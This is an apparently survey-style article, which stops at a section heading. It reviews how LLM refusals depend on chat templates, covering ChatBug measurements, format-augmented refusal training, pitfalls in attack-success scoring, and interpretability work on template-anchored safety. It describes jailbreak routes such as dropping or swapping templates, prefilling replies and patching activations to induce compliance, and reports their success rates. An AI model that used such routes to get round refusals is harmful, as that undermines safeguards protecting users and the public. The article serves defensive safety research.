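# Training refusals under varied chat templates and role markers

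## Chat templates, role markers and refusal data

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation. To teach it to refuse, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. The model then declines most plainly worded harmful requests. Nearly all these pairs share a layout in which the request sits between reserved symbols and labels that mark it as the user's turn, and the refusal follows a label that marks the assistant's turn. Refusal often weakens when someone sends the same request without that layout or in another model's layout.

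Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tried to remove this dependence, mainly by training models on refusals in many layouts, including incomplete and wrong ones. The method works if refusal no longer depends on format, even for formats that never occurred in training, and the model still follows instructions as well as before in its normal layout. The second condition is needed because training could make a model refuse in every format just by making it overcautious or less capable.

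### From a conversation to a token sequence

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary) and predicts what comes next, so a conversation must be converted into tokens before the model can continue it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source library for running language models, describes the conversion. An application holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. A chat template, a small script stored with the model's tokenizer, turns the list into one string, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. The template adds control tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries for structure such as the start or end of a turn, and role markers, which show whether a turn belongs to the system (standing directions, usually from whoever deploys the model),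 the user or the assistant.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a prompt with a single user message as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins token sequences end to end. The first b opens a turn and r₁ labels it as the user's. Then comes m, the message, which is the only part the user typed. The token e closes the turn, the second b opens another, and r₂ labels that one as the assistant's. The string stops there, inside an open assistant turn, so the likeliest continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without this ending a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

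Real templates don't always fit the formula. Some models have no special token before the reply, so r₂ is empty. Others add more text after that token. For example, Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows a prompt that ends with an empty block for the model's reasoning. A system message adds another block at the front, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), which compares the templates of Qwen, Llama-3 and Phi-3.5, notes that some models' templates insert a knowledge cutoff and the current date by default. The template comes from fine-tuning, so models built on the same base can use different markers, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do. A model's canonical template is the one its developer trained it with and intends people to use.

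### Refusal data and its loss

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt and a target reply and raises the probability of the target. For a request x and a reply y with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the loss as Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation defines it, written here for the reply alone, is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | T₀(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request before any formatting, T₀ is the canonical template, and T₀(x) is the formatted string, which Jiang and colleagues call x. The sum runs over the assistant's tokens only. The software still feeds in the whole string but gives every other position a label that the loss function skips, so the model learns how to respond to a harmful request but is not trained to write one. Developers do not always use this setting. Hugging Face's trainer uses it by default for data stored as prompt and completion, but developers have to switch it on for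 conversations.

Refusal data rarely come alone, because a model that trains on nothing but refusals soon refuses everything. The baseline in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) applies the same log-likelihood to safety examples and general instructions together. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) takes its safety examples from BeaverTails, a set of 330,000 prompt-response pairs with human labels, and keeps only those that more than two crowd-workers rated and all rated alike. Averaged over whatever mixture the developer settles on, the loss is

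L = −E[log p(y | T₀(x))]

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to replies after requests formatted with the canonical template, T₀. Suppose two versions of the model, A and B, give identical probabilities to every reply after T₀(x), for every x. After the same requests in some other template T, A refuses 99 times in 100 and B refuses once in 100. Neither the loss nor its gradient has a term evaluated at T(x), so the two versions have equal losses and the training objective does not favor A.

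That leaves behaviour under T unconstrained, but not necessarily unsafe. The same weights process both strings, so an update computed on T₀(x) also changes the model's behaviour after T(x), and may well make refusal more likely there. How far refusal carries over has to be measured.

With format augmentation, the developer draws a template T from a set for each example and minimises −E[log p(y | T(x))] over both requests and templates. The loss then includes a term for each template in the set. The argument about A and B still applies to templates outside the set.

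Refusal data usually comes in a single format, partly because the trainer automatically applies the model's chat template to any conversational dataset. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) follows the official template of each model family in its safety fine-tuning. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) starts from base models, which have no chat format, and teaches safe responses in one layout of headed sections. That layout becomes the canonical format for the resulting models, and, as with a chat template, the loss does not constrain how they respond in any other format.

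### One refusal pair in four layouts

This example uses a single training pair, with a harmful request, which can stay a placeholder, and a one-sentence refusal. The table describes in words what surrounds the request and the refusal.

| Layout | Before the request | Between the request and the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| ChatML-style | A control token that opens a turn, then the word "user" | A control token that closes the turn, another that opens the next, then the word "assistant" |
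| Plain "User/Assistant" | The word "User" and a colon, as ordinary text | A line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon |
| Instruction-and-response | A sentence announcing a task, then a heading for the instruction | A heading for the response |
| Unmarked prompt | Nothing | Nothing |

The target is the same refusal in every row. ChatML is an OpenAI format that Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) recommended for new chat models. Vicuna, an early open chat model, uses the plain layout, and the third layout comes from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model of the same period. In the last row, nothing shows where the request ends, so adding another clause to the request is as valid a continuation as answering it.

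If the developer trains in the first row only, the other three strings never enter the loss. They may also differ more as tokens than they do as text. Jiang and colleagues found that the tokenizers of Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 each split ChatML's turn markers into several ordinary tokens. A model that never trained on ChatML therefore receives punctuation and word fragments where a ChatML model receives one reserved token.

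### Kinds of format augmentation

Jiang and colleagues write a mismatched prompt as b′ ⊕ r₁′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r₂′, where a prime marks an altered or dropped part and the message m stays intact. This notation covers the first three kinds below but must be extended for the other two.

- **Another model's template.** All the structural parts change together, and the result is still a coherent format, only not this model's.
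- **Deleted markers.** Some or all of b, e, r₁ and r₂ disappear. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, test three deletions separately: the tokens at sequence and turn boundaries, the role markers, and the whole template. The separation is worth the trouble. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 48.75% with only the role markers gone and to 32.13% with everything gone, so removing more structure does not always do more damage.
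- **Corrupted markers.** The markers are present but wrong: doubled, misspelt or cut short.
- **Swapped roles.** The request appears under the assistant's or the system's label. As a training variation this needs care, because there are cases in which the role of a text ought to change how much authority it has.
- **Moved message parts.** The system text comes after the request, the request spreads over two turns, or some text follows r₂, so that the reply begins with words the model did not choose.

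A developer can train on any of these, and an evaluator can test with any of them. The choice of which to train on and which to test with matters a good deal later.

### How such formats arise innocently

People may change the chat format deliberately to get around a refusal, but many mismatches are accidental. Before Hugging Face introduced chat templates in 2023, its library stored chat formatting per model class, so every checkpoint of the LLaMA class got the same formatting, whatever format its developer had trained it in. Hugging Face called the wrong format a "silent error" because the program raises no exception and the model just performs worse. Storing a template with each model fixed much of this, but smaller faults remain. For example, a developer who formats the text first and tokenizes it afterwards can easily duplicate special tokens.

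Servers can also supply chat templates. In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that one of their eleven test models, Gemma 4 31B, had no real template in its own file. Ollama, the program they used to run models locally, supplied one instead, which added fifteen to sixteen tokens per prompt, about seven more than the documented markers account for. They suspected that two versions of Ollama might format prompts differently, but found that the templates were identical. They could not check the template for a model on a hosted service because the provider assembled it and kept no record of it. Users also share their own templates. For example, *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers a replacement for the official Qwen templates in several popular servers.

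Completion interfaces accept a raw string and leave all the formatting to the caller. Jiang and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure service offered GPT-3.5 in this way. Evaluation software can also leave prompts unformatted. According to its *Chat Templates* guide, the common benchmarking tool lm-evaluation-harness formats prompts for a chat model when the user sets a flag. Without the flag, a safety score measures the model's behavior on unmarked prompts, even if the user didn't intend that.

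Third parties also bring their own layouts. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) compares versions of Llama 2-Chat fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, some in the bare Alpaca layout and others in that layout inside Llama's chat markers. Both are natural choices for a developer with Alpaca-style data. Even safety researchers use their own layouts. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) used one Alpaca layout for four chat models from different publishers, for uniformity, when studying how the models distinguish malicious questions from normal ones.

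### Measuring refusal and its cost

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful response, so a lower rate is safer. Researchers identify harmful responses by phrase matching or with a judge model. Phrase matching counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase from a list, and as a successful attack otherwise. *Every Sample Counts* looks only for four openings, such as "i'm sorry" and "i cannot". This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts nonsense and unusually worded refusals as compliance. A judge model is a second language model that reads the response and rates it. Judge models also make errors and sometimes rate the same response differently, so ASRs from different judges are not comparable.

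The format gap of a template T is

ASR(T) − ASR(T₀)

in percentage points, with the same requests, sampling settings and scoring on both sides. It can be negative. By phrase matching, Mistral's ASR in Jiang and colleagues' tests fell from 24.0% under its own template to 10.8% under Vicuna's. The gap also hides the level: 1% rising to 6% and 60% rising to 65% are the same five points, and a developer can close a gap by making the canonical side worse. Both terms belong in any report of it.

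The choice of scoring method matters most when the prompt format is most unusual. Gu and colleagues sent 640 prompts to Gemma 4 31B twice, with its chat template and without. Phrase matching gave a gap of 52.5 points between the two. On the 320 attack prompts in the sample, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 gave a gap of 18 points, WildGuard about 9, and the JailbreakBench judge minus 12. None of the four estimates is usable, because 246 of the 320 responses without the template were degenerate, almost all of them repetition loops, compared with one of 320 with it. Loops contain no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counted them as compliance. The judges did little better. Of the 115 responses without the template that Llama Guard 3 scored as unsafe, across attack and control prompts, 94 were degenerate. This failure in one model does not invalidate the gaps measured on other models, but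 an ASR for unmarked prompts needs a check for broken output before it is interpreted as harm.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Li and colleagues repeat a well-known example, a question about how to kill a process, which sounds violent but is about a computer program. The over-refusal rate needs to be measured under T as well as T₀, because a model that refused every unmarked prompt, including requests for recipes, would have an ASR of zero on those prompts.

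Researchers measure usefulness with instruction-following scores. Jiang and colleagues use MT-Bench, in which a strong model grades answers to two-turn questions out of ten. *Every Sample Counts* uses AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each answer with a reference model's. Budathoki and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which counts word overlap with a reference answer and so partly rewards similar wording. A drop in any of these scores is informative, but a flat score is weaker evidence that usefulness is unchanged, because the scores are averages over short, ordinary questions.

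### Three goals that are easy to confuse

The claims that a low ASR after format augmentation can support depend on which templates the researchers tested. Refusal is easiest to achieve under formats included in training, since the loss has a term for each of them. A low ASR on these formats shows that the model can learn to refuse in several layouts, much as it learned to refuse in the first.

Refusal under held-out formats is harder, and it is what "independent of format" ought to mean. No term in the loss measures it. A test template that differs from a training template only in the spelling of its markers is a mild test, while a kind of change absent from training, such as swapped roles after training on deleted markers, is a severe one. Jiang and colleagues held out 40% of the requests in AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, to test their retrained model, but holding out requests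 does not show whether the model would refuse in a format absent from its training.

The remaining goal is to preserve behaviour under the canonical template. Most people will only ever use the model in that format, so a small loss there can outweigh a large gain elsewhere. Checking this takes more than one metric, because over-refusal can rise while the MT-Bench average stays the same. ASR(T₀) can also rise gradually while both stay the same, because refusals in the canonical format now share the model's capacity with those in a dozen other layouts.

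## The first measurements and the first augmented training, 2024

In June 2024 Jiang and colleagues published measurements of how much refusal weakens when a model's chat template is missing or wrong. They named the weakness ChatBug and attributed it to chat templates setting a rigid format that the model has to follow but users don't. They also retrained one model on refusals in altered formats to see whether the weakness would go away. They presented a peer-reviewed version at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025.

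### Five models without their templates

The study covers eight models, all now several generations old. Vicuna-7B v1.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct have open weights, while GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus ran on their developers' servers. The interfaces for Gemini and the two Claude models did not let callers change the template, so the format tests cover only the other five. For Gemini and the Claude models, the claim that all eight share the weakness is based on a different test, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply.

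Each of the five models received the 520 AdvBench requests in its canonical template, then as unmarked prompts. The researchers also tried two foreign templates, ChatML and Vicuna's plain "User/Assistant" layout. They scored every response twice, by phrase matching and with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier built on Llama 3. Each cell below shows the ASR by phrase matching, then by Llama Guard 2.

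| Model | Canonical template | No markers | Vicuna's template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | (its own) | 52.3% / 37.9% |
| Mistral | 24.0% / 22.9% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 10.8% / 4.6% | 12.9% / 9.0% |
| Llama-2 | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 5.6% / 3.3% |
| Llama-3 | 1.1% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 50.0% | 1.2% / 1.5% | 1.3% / 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 86.5% / 76.9% | 86.2% / 77.7% | (not reported) |

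All five models refused less without markers. The clearest case is Llama-3, for which the judge found no harmful responses in the model's own template but found them for half the requests without it. Llama-2 had the lowest ASR without the template, at 12.7%. Llama-3 is the later model from the same developer, and the two refuse about equally well in their own templates, so a low canonical ASR is evidently a poor predictor of the ASR without markers.

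Jiang and colleagues also compared the probability the model assigned to a harmful response after the unmarked prompt and after the canonical one. Across 50 instructions, removing the markers multiplied that probability by about 10¹⁰ on average. The ASR is a better guide to what a user would see, because a few very large ratios can dominate the average, and a response whose probability starts near zero can gain ten orders of magnitude and still be unlikely.

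### Refusal under another model's template

The results in the two right-hand columns of the table are in some ways more surprising than those for the unmarked prompts. Llama-3's rate of harmful responses stayed near 1% in both foreign templates, although half its responses were harmful when it had no template. Its ordinary safety training, whatever formats that used, was enough for refusal to carry over to two other models' templates. Llama-2 behaved similarly, and Mistral was safer in both foreign templates than in its own.

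Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety alignment transfers between templates, but their data support this for only three of the five models. For the other two, using another model's template was about as bad as using none. The judge's figures for Vicuna were 37.9% in ChatML and 40.4% without markers, and those for GPT-3.5 were 77.7% in Vicuna's template and 76.9% without markers.

It's not obvious what separates the two groups. Strength of refusal in the canonical template doesn't explain it, because Mistral was the weakest there and its refusals still carried over. Tokenization doesn't explain it either, because the tokenizers of Vicuna and Llama-2 break ChatML's markers into exactly the same pieces, yet by phrase matching Vicuna's ASR in ChatML was 52.3% and Llama-2's was 5.6%. These two models also share a pretrained base. According to LMSYS's model description page, *vicuna 7b v1.5*,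 Vicuna is Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Llama-2-Chat had Meta's own, much more safety-focused fine-tuning. The difference between the two models therefore most likely comes from the fine-tuning, though a comparison of two models can't show which part of it.

Transfer of this kind makes it harder to credit format augmentation for later results. A model trained on several templates might refuse in a new one even without that training, as Llama-3 would have. Researchers therefore need to compare refusals in the new template before and after the extra training, and they can't measure an improvement in a template where the model already refused.

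In July 2024, Lin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that even very small changes to a model's own template can weaken refusal considerably in most of the open models they tested.

### Why Vicuna has two such different scores

Without markers, Vicuna's ASR was 90.6% by phrase matching and 40.4% by the judge, Llama Guard 2. Of the 520 responses, about 471 had no stock refusal phrase, and the judge classified about 210 as harmful. So at least 261 responses, half the test, had no stock refusal phrase but were not classified as harmful.

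Jiang and colleagues don't break these responses down. Many were probably off-topic or broken text, which phrase matching counts as compliance. *SafeDecoding* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, added a second measure because of off-topic responses.

The error also varies with the format. In ChatML, Vicuna's two scores are 14 points apart, compared with 50 without markers. Lin and colleagues, who also used phrase matching, read 80 of their outputs and agreed with the automatic label on 74. Their templates were almost intact, however, and the same accuracy may not hold for unmarked prompts.

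Without markers, Vicuna was the worst of the four open models by phrase matching, but only the third worst by the judge, after Mistral and Llama-3. The basic finding holds under either measure, since a rise in compliance from 3.7% to 40.4% is still very large. But it isn't fair to summarize the result as "Vicuna complies with nine harmful requests in ten when the template is missing." The judge's figure of 40.4% has its own errors, but it is safer to quote.

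### Retraining Vicuna on altered formats

Jiang and colleagues then tried to repair Vicuna, chosen because it had the highest average ASR across all their tests. They took the 60% of AdvBench that they had not held out for testing, rewrote those requests in altered formats and paired each one with the same predefined refusal. They call this adversarial training, and it is an early and rather blunt form of format augmentation. The training set also included examples in which the assistant's turn already began with words of compliance, so the benefits and drawbacks can't be attributed to the altered formats alone.

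They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. One run lasted 5 epochs (passes through the training set), and another lasted 20.

For comparison they tested two defences that leave Vicuna's weights alone. Self-Reminder adds a sentence before the conversation and another after the request, both telling the model to be responsible. SafeDecoding changes how the model chooses its first words. It uses a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to refuse, and for the first two tokens of the reply it replaces the usual probability p with

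p + α(p′ − p)

where p′ is the probability from the second copy and α is 3. Tokens that the refusing copy prefers therefore become much likelier, and after two tokens the original model carries on alone.

| Vicuna with | Canonical template | No markers | ChatML | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 52.3% / 37.9% | 6.28 or 6.70 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.4% / 5.8% | 23.3% / 16.3% | 3.8% / 2.7% | 6.07 |
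| SafeDecoding | 0.2% / 0.0% | 75.4% / 55.0% | 5.0% / 3.3% | 5.93 |
| Training, 5 epochs | 1.3% / 0.0% | 1.3% / 2.6% | 35.3% / 33.3% | 6.15 |
| Training, 20 epochs | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.02 |

After 20 epochs, the retrained model gave no harmful responses in any of these three formats by either score. Neither of the other defences came close to this on unmarked prompts. SafeDecoding raised the judge's ASR on those prompts from 40.4% to 55.0%, while the phrase-matching score fell.

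The 5-epoch run is more informative because the repair was uneven. Without markers, the ASR measured by phrase matching fell from 90.6% to 1.3%. In ChatML it fell only from 52.3% to 35.3%, and the ASR measured by the judge fell from 37.9% to 33.3%. This suggests that at that stage Vicuna had learned to refuse in some formats but not in others.

The paper doesn't list the training formats, so it is unclear whether ChatML was among them. The researchers say only that the examples came from the two kinds of attack they study, and they count ChatML as an instance of one. The zeros after 20 epochs would be evidence of transfer to a new format if ChatML was held out of training, but otherwise they show only that the model took longer to learn it. The researchers don't claim transfer or describe any format as held out, so the cautious reading is that they tested new requests in familiar formats.

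Even as a test of new requests, the test was smaller than the stated 40% split implies. Forty percent of 520 is 208, but the rates for the retrained models don't fit 208 requests. They fit 156, of which two requests are 1.3% and 55 are 35.3%. With 156 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the split. In the main text, the researchers alter the formats before dividing the data, which could put the same request in both parts. In the appendix, they divide the requests first, which is sounder.

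Lin and colleagues ran a small test that separates changes seen in training from new ones. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B twice on the same 1,000 general instructions, once unaltered and once with one of their small changes added to every example. When they tested both models with that change, the attack success rate was 99% for the first and 23% for the second. But the second model remained vulnerable to other, similar changes. This was a side experiment on one model, and the training examples weren't refusal data, but it suggests that training on one altered format may not protect against similar ones.

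### What the retraining cost

Jiang and colleagues conclude that augmented training works, but "at the cost of significantly degrading model performance". They measure the degradation with MT-Bench, which scores models out of ten. Retrained Vicuna scores 6.15 after 5 epochs and 6.02 after 20. One version of their paper gives Vicuna's score before retraining as 6.28, which makes the losses 0.13 and 0.26 points. Another version gives it as 6.70, which makes them 0.55 and 0.68.

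The higher starting score is probably not a fair baseline. It is identical to the score for undefended Vicuna in *SafeDecoding*, so the researchers may have copied it from there instead of measuring it alongside the others. Scoring clearly differs between the two papers, because Vicuna with the SafeDecoding defence scored 6.63 in *SafeDecoding* but 5.93 in the later study, with the same default settings and what appears to be the same model. That difference of 0.70 points is larger than the 0.68 drop from the starting score, so if the baseline was copied, the change of set-up could explain the entire drop.

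A drop of 0.26 from the lower baseline is more believable, but it may be noise. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page, the benchmark has 80 two-turn conversations, which gives 160 ratings per model. If the ratings for one model have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a reasonable guess for this scale, the standard error of the average is 2.5 divided by the square root of 160, or about 0.2. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of that noise, but 0.26 is still not clearly different from zero. The study gives one score per model and no confidence interval.

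*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found MT-Bench too coarse for such comparisons. It computed 95% confidence intervals for models' scores on several benchmarks by resampling the judgments, then checked how often two models' intervals did not overlap. The intervals were separate for 22.6% of model pairs on MT-Bench and 87.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark the paper introduces.

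To show how much the loss matters, Jiang and colleagues write that Vicuna was comparable to Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat before retraining and worse than Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat afterwards. That would be a large fall, since the first Llama model has ten times as many parameters as the second. But Vicuna's score before retraining, 6.28, was already below the reported scores of both models. The *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), a copy of the rankings from the Chatbot Arena website, lists Llama-2-70b-chat at 6.86, and *SafeDecoding* reports 6.38 for Llama-2-7b-chat.

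Whatever the true loss is, it isn't specific to augmentation. Self-Reminder scored 6.07 and SafeDecoding 5.93, both lower than the 5-epoch model, and SafeDecoding also scored lower than the 20-epoch model. Self-Reminder only adds two pieces of text to the prompt. If that lowers the MT-Bench score as much as retraining does, then either almost any push towards caution lowers it a little or the baseline score is too high in all of these comparisons.

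The training was also harsher than augmentation requires. The model trained on a few hundred harmful requests for 20 epochs, always with the same sentence as the target answer and, in the main experiment, with no harmless examples to balance them. Such training should make a model somewhat less useful in any format. The researchers also tested nothing between 5 epochs, when ChatML was still a problem, and 20, when it no longer was.

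In a further experiment, reported in the appendix, the researchers added harmless examples from AlpacaEval, varying the harmless share (20% or 80%) and the number of epochs (5 or 20). The four MT-Bench scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36. The best run, with 20% harmless examples and 5 epochs, scored slightly above untrained Vicuna (6.28) and had the lowest ASR of the four. The run that scored 5.26 still had an ASR of 28.9% in ChatML by phrase matching. The most useful model was therefore also the safest, so these runs don't show a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The 1.1-point spread among them is also several times the 0.26-point loss in the main experiment, so the training settings seem to matter more than the decision to augment. The researchers leave the search for better settings to future work.

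The evidence for a "significant" trade-off is weak. It comes from one 7B model with little safety training of its own, a drop that may be within the noise, and an untuned training recipe. But MT-Bench could easily have missed the most likely downside of augmentation, because it presents its questions in the model's normal template.

Jiang and colleagues don't say in the appendix whether the harmless examples also appeared in altered formats. If they didn't, every altered format in the training data came with a refusal, and the simplest rule for the model to learn was to refuse anything in an unusual layout. A model that learned this rule would do well on both the ASR and MT-Bench. Jiang and colleagues report no test with harmless requests in altered formats, so their results can't distinguish this model from one that recognises harm in any format. In 2025, other researchers began to vary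 the format of harmless prompts too.

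## Why refusal comes to depend on the template

Training on one template allows a model to tie its refusals to that template, but the loss doesn't require this. It therefore doesn't explain why Llama-3 gave no harmful responses in its own template but gave harmful responses to half the same requests without markers. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) proposes an explanation. In every training conversation, the same few template tokens stand between the request and the reply. The researchers think a model learns to collect its judgement of harm in those tokens and then relies mainly on that judgement when deciding whether to refuse. They call this template-anchored safety alignment.

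### Where a judgement of harm could sit

For each token in a prompt, a language model keeps a list of numbers called an activation, which it updates in every layer. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head gives weights only to that token and the ones before it, then copies a vector called a value from each of those positions in proportion to its weight.

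This limits where the judgement can be. Of the markers in Jiang and colleagues' formula, b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂, only those after the message m can hold information about it. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the activation at the last marker. Leong and colleagues call these closing markers the template region. In Llama-3's template, the region has five tokens: one that ends the user's turn, the word "assistant" with a control token on either side, and a double line break.

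They studied six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2 in two sizes, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. For every head, they added up the attention that the last input position gives to a region R and compared the averages:

δ(R) = attention to R for harmful requests − attention to R for harmless requests

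In all six models, the heads with large shifts in attention mostly shifted it away from the request and towards the template region. In one Llama-3-8B head, for example, attention focuses on the word "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but on the word "assistant" when the request is harmful.

The researchers give averages over all heads for two models. Each row adds up to zero because a head's attention weights always add up to one.

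| Model | Text before the request | Request | Template region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +0.153 | −0.178 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.005 | −0.050 | +0.045 |

Llama-3 fits the hypothesis well, since nine-tenths of the attention that left the request went to the template region. In Llama-2, only about a seventh went there, and nearly all the rest went to the first token of the prompt, which often receives attention when no other token is useful to a head. This looks more like a partial exception to Leong and colleagues' account than a supplement to it, as they treat it. Llama-2 also lost less of its refusal than Llama-3 in Jiang and colleagues' tests without markers, as the hypothesis would predict, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

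### The refusal direction

Attention weights show where a head reads, but not whether what it reads changes the outcome. To test that, the researchers needed a number for how strongly a model leans towards refusing. They took their method from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal. The refusal direction is a difference of means:

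r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is the average activation over a set of requests, at one layer and one token position. The score of a new activation h is the dot product h · r, and a higher score means h is more like the activations from harmful requests.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three harmful requests have activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three harmless ones have (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference is r = (4, 1). The average harmful request scores 4 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 22 and the average harmless one scores 5. All three harmful requests score above the midpoint, 13.5, and all three harmless ones score below it.

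Suppose a harmful request has activation (5, 1) in the canonical template, which scores 21. Without markers its activation is (2, 2), which scores 10, on the harmless side of the midpoint. Removing the markers may have moved every activation by the same amount, (−3, 1). The harmful average would then score 11 and the harmless average −6, still 17 points apart. In that case the model separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before, and this request falls on the harmless side only because the old cut-off is now in the wrong place. A shift along r is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also measure harmless requests in the altered format.

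Even with that control, a shift is only correlational evidence. Adding r to the activations provides stronger evidence. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) did this at every token position, and the models refused harmful and harmless prompts alike, so the direction is enough to produce refusal. That still doesn't show that a missing template weakens refusal by reducing this score. A direct test would restore only the lost component along r in an unmarked prompt and see whether refusal returns, then remove the same component under the canonical template and see whether refusal disappears. Researchers have since measured similar shifts for swapped roles and for distilled models, but those are also only correlational evidence.

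The averages also depend on which requests go into them. Leong and colleagues took harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a set of requests for testing jailbreaks, and harmless ones from Alpaca's instruction data. Their score separated the two with 98.7% accuracy in cross-validation. But the two sources also differ in topic and wording, even when the requests are matched for length.

### Changing what the template tokens carry

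In their main experiment, Leong and colleagues ran a harmful request and its harmless partner separately. They then replaced some of the values in the harmful run with values from the harmless one, either at the request's tokens or at the template's. This technique is called activation patching. They expressed the effect as a fraction of the full difference between the two requests. With s for the score along r, it is

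(s(harmful) − s(patched)) / (s(harmful) − s(harmless))

A result of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the harmful request now gets the same score as the harmless one. (The researchers subtract the averages in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign of the score.) They did not patch the last position because the score comes from that position.

Patching a small number of heads changed the score a lot at the template tokens but only a little at the request's tokens. In most of the models, the gap between the two remained wide as the researchers patched more heads. They plot these results as curves and don't list the values.

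They then kept the patch in place while the model wrote its whole reply to requests from HarmBench. The model often complied, even though the requests were unchanged and it still received its canonical template. The success rates were comparable to or higher than those of three established jailbreak methods, and clearly higher on both Llama-3 models. These are best-case rates, because the researchers had chosen the share of heads that worked best for each model on a separate set of requests. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it is useful for studying models but a user could not apply it in a chat.

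In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava (2026) found that redirecting what certain attention heads read damages refusal in ways that removing those heads does not. This indirectly supports the role of attention, but the work doesn't single out template tokens.

The patching shows that the model's decision passes through the template region, but not that the region is special to safety. The last token may get all its information about a request by the same route, including the topic and the kind of answer needed. In one case, with values from an unrelated harmless request in place, Llama-3 began its reply to a harmful request with "A simple math problem!" and then carried on with the harmful answer. The template tokens had evidently carried over information about the other request that was unrelated to harm. A comparison with a harmless distinction, such as that between cooking and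 history questions, would show whether refusal relies on the region more than other behaviour does.

### Detaching refusal from the template

If refusal depends on one small region, shifting that dependence elsewhere might make refusal harder to defeat. Leong and colleagues first looked at how jailbreaks affect the template region in Llama-3-8B. When an attack failed, the signs of harm in the last few template tokens were weak in the early layers but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of a plain harmful request. When an attack succeeded, they rose only a little.

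The researchers then took a refusal direction from the template region and used it to monitor the reply as the model wrote it. At each token, the rule is

h ← h + αr if h · r > λ

where λ is a threshold between typical harmful and harmless replies, and α sets the strength of the correction (1 for Llama-3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-2-9B). When a reply starts to look harmful, the rule pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise it does nothing. The table shows attack success rates without and with this change.

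| Attack | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, a hand-written role-play prompt | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| AmpleGCG, machine-generated suffixes | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| PAIR, automatic rewriting of the request | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but the researchers chose the layer, token position and threshold using successful AmpleGCG and PAIR attacks. AIM on Gemma is therefore the only result for an attack that was both new to the monitor and effective without it, and the rule stopped that attack completely. The researchers don't report how often the rule interrupts harmless replies or whether it affects answer quality.

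"Detaching" overstates the change, since the weights stay the same and the researchers acknowledge that the learned shortcut is still there. A good monitor on the reply would probably reduce attack success regardless of where the model made its original judgement, so the table is weak evidence for anchoring. It does show that a direction computed at the template tokens also identifies harm in the reply. The model therefore represents harm in other places too, whatever it relies on when it decides to refuse, and training could in principle teach it to use those representations.

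### Refusal in the first words of the reply

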